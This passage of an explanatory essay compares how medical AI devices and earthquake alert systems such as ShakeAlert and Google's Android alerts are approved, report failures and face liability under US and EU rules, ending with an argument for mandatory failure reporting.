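Many older products may never have to meet the new duties. The law covers a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A blood-cell reader that a private laboratory bought in 2027 could therefore stay in use under device law alone, as long as the manufacturer made no major changes to it. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid large updates, including ones that might make the device safer.

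The industry wanted medical devices to follow device law only. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe, argues that a company selling cancer-detection software already has to prove the software's clinical validity and monitor its safety, so a second assessment would add no useful check. The final law partly addresses this complaint by allowing a single application for the bodies that assess compliance with both device law and the AI Act. It also lets the European Commission remove AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

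A shortage of assessors could be a more serious problem. Existing notified bodies can assess AI under temporary terms for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Those terms expire about six months before the medical duties begin, so the bodies will probably need a new designation. Team-NB, which represents them, complains that governments have not set up the procedure after almost two years. The rules could also change again before they take effect. The Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, and the Council of the European Union reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

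### Who may warn the public

Most countries make a government agency responsible for official warnings. In the United States, the National Weather Service warns of storms and floods, the USGS handles earthquake alerts, and state or local officials usually decide whether to order an evacuation. Agencies need permission from the Federal Emergency Management Agency to send Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones in a chosen area without an app. The false Nevada earthquake alert went out through this system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems, according to the USGS.

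Permission to use an official channel is different from approval of the software that produces the warning. The USGS and its partners tested ShakeAlert themselves, and no independent regulator checked its false-alert rate the way the FDA checks a medical device.

Google can send earthquake alerts through Android without using the official channel. In many countries, no law requires it to show a regulator how often its system misses earthquakes. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes software that dispatches ambulances, but not software that warns the public of earthquakes, storms or floods. Europe therefore requires outside approval for a blood-cell reader that works on one slide at a time, but usually not for an alert system that reaches millions of people.

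Japan regulates private warnings more strictly. Its Meteorological Service Act generally reserves official-style warnings of storms, earthquakes and tsunamis for the Japan Meteorological Agency. A company needs the agency's permission to forecast the weather or earthquake shaking as a business, and it must meet technical standards.

Two United Nations agencies advise governments on AI in disaster warning. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) encourages national weather services to use AI forecasts, but wants them to remain the authoritative source of warnings. Conflicting alerts can make people hesitate, and a national service knows more about local conditions and can coordinate with rescue teams. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) leads work on delivering warnings in the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative and promotes a common format for alerts, so that one message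 can reach phones, television and sirens. The two agencies also worked with the UN Environment Programme on guidance about data, models and communication when AI is used for natural disasters.

Neither agency can license or ban a company's alert system. To follow the WMO's advice, a government would have to write the rule into its own law or make an agreement with the company.

### Two alert failures and two explanations

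USGS published its preliminary explanation of the false Nevada alert on 13 January 2026, 40 days after the event. It identified the five stations involved by type of fault and admitted that its safeguards were insufficient.

Google's warning system underestimated the earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023. The company told the BBC that year that the system had "worked well", according to The Decoder. It published its account of the failure in *Science* in July 2025, about 29 months after the earthquakes. Elizabeth Reddy, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, said she was "really frustrated that it took so long".

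The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because a scientific paper with new simulations takes longer than a one-page notice of preliminary findings. The USGS could also hardly stay silent, since everyone who received the false alert knew that something had gone wrong. But Google could have published a preliminary notice too. Until its paper came out, governments and users had no way to know how badly the system had performed, and some may have relied on it too much.

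A missed alert is especially easy to hide. Someone whose phone stays silent can't tell whether the system failed, the phone was offline or the predicted shaking was too weak. Only Google has the full alert records, and it chooses which failures to study and when to publish the results. It later published much more about the Marmara earthquake, including the failure of the "Take Action" alerts, but The Decoder reported that Google had released no data on how the system performed in Myanmar's 2025 earthquake.

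### Who has to report a failure?

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors can report voluntarily. The public can search these reports in a database called MAUDE.

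| | Medical AI in the US | Medical AI in the EU | ShakeAlert | Google's earthquake alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks it before release? | The FDA | Usually a notified body | The USGS and its partners | Google |
| Who must report serious failures? | Manufacturers and hospitals | Manufacturers | No comparable legal duty | Usually nobody |
| Who receives the reports? | The FDA, and manufacturers for some hospital reports | National authorities | The USGS investigates its own failures | Google investigates its own failures |
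| What can the public see? | Individual reports and recalls | Mainly safety notices about corrective action | Whatever the USGS publishes, plus records people request by law | Whatever Google publishes |

European manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. Regulators also publish manufacturers' notices about corrective action on national websites. Ren and colleagues had to search the websites of 18 countries to collect these notices, so a hospital in one country could easily miss a warning published in another.

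The medical systems have a weakness too, because a software error can be reported only if staff suspect the software. If a technologist accepts a wrong label and the patient's leukaemia is found a month later, the hospital may record a human error and never mention the software. Checking a random sample of cleared slides would catch some of these errors.

### Who is liable?

A patient whose cancer goes undetected can usually sue the doctor or laboratory for negligence, and the court would ask whether the staff took reasonable care. Having relied on the software's normal result is a weak defence for a laboratory if the device's intended use makes the operator responsible for identifying each cell.

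The patient may also be able to sue the manufacturer over a defective product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval blocks many such claims under state law. An earlier ruling, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), generally allowed them for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, because that process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. Manufacturers of nearly all AI devices on the FDA's list can therefore still face these claims, but they can argue that the operator should have caught the error.

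New European rules make it easier to sue over software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove. These rules should help patients most when the error lies inside a learned model that outsiders can't examine.

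Suing a warning agency is usually harder. After a storm drowned several American fishermen in 1980, their families argued that the National Weather Service should have repaired a broken weather buoy. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Brown v. United States* (1986) because the law protects many of the government's policy choices from lawsuits. Individual experts have less certain protection. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake. Two years later, an appeals court cleared the scientists but only reduced the official's sentence.

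Someone hurt in an earthquake after receiving no alert from Google would face different obstacles. They would probably have to show that Google had a legal duty to warn them and that a few seconds' notice would have prevented the injury. Someone who was asleep in a building that collapsed would find the second point very hard to prove.

### Do heavier rules delay useful tools?

Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who founded the software company GigHz, co-wrote a study of AI device authorisations. In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), he calls for honest testing but adds that "delaying something useful has a cost, too". If a tool would save 20 lives a year, delaying it by a year for extra testing would mean 20 more deaths. Small companies may also be unable to afford a long trial, which could leave hospitals with fewer products.

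The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance which tools are useful. For example, the large English trial of AI sorting for chest X-rays found that it did not clearly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. A wrong guess can also kill people, and how many die depends on how quickly someone discovers the mistake.

Suppose a new tool has a 70% chance of saving 20 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 30 extra deaths a year. A one-year trial would reliably show which is true. The table shows the average effect of releasing the tool now instead of waiting for the trial.

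| Time to discover and withdraw a harmful tool | Lives saved by an early release | Deaths caused by an early release | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 0.3 × 90 = 27 | 13 more deaths |
| 6 months | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | 9.5 fewer deaths |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for early release depends on good monitoring. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI devices, accepting more uncertainty before release and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Current reporting systems for narrow AI look too weak to support relaxing the requirements before release by much, since more than half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had no matching report.

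In earthquake warning, the argument against requiring prior approval is stronger. Google's alerts reach countries with no national system, including Venezuela, and waiting for dozens of governments to approve the software could have left people there with no warning. But a duty to report failures wouldn't delay any alert. Governments could require every operator of a large alert system, public or private, to publish its magnitude estimates, alert areas and delivery times within, say, 60 days of a major earthquake. Google already collects most of this information, and the USGS has shown that a preliminary account can be published within that time.
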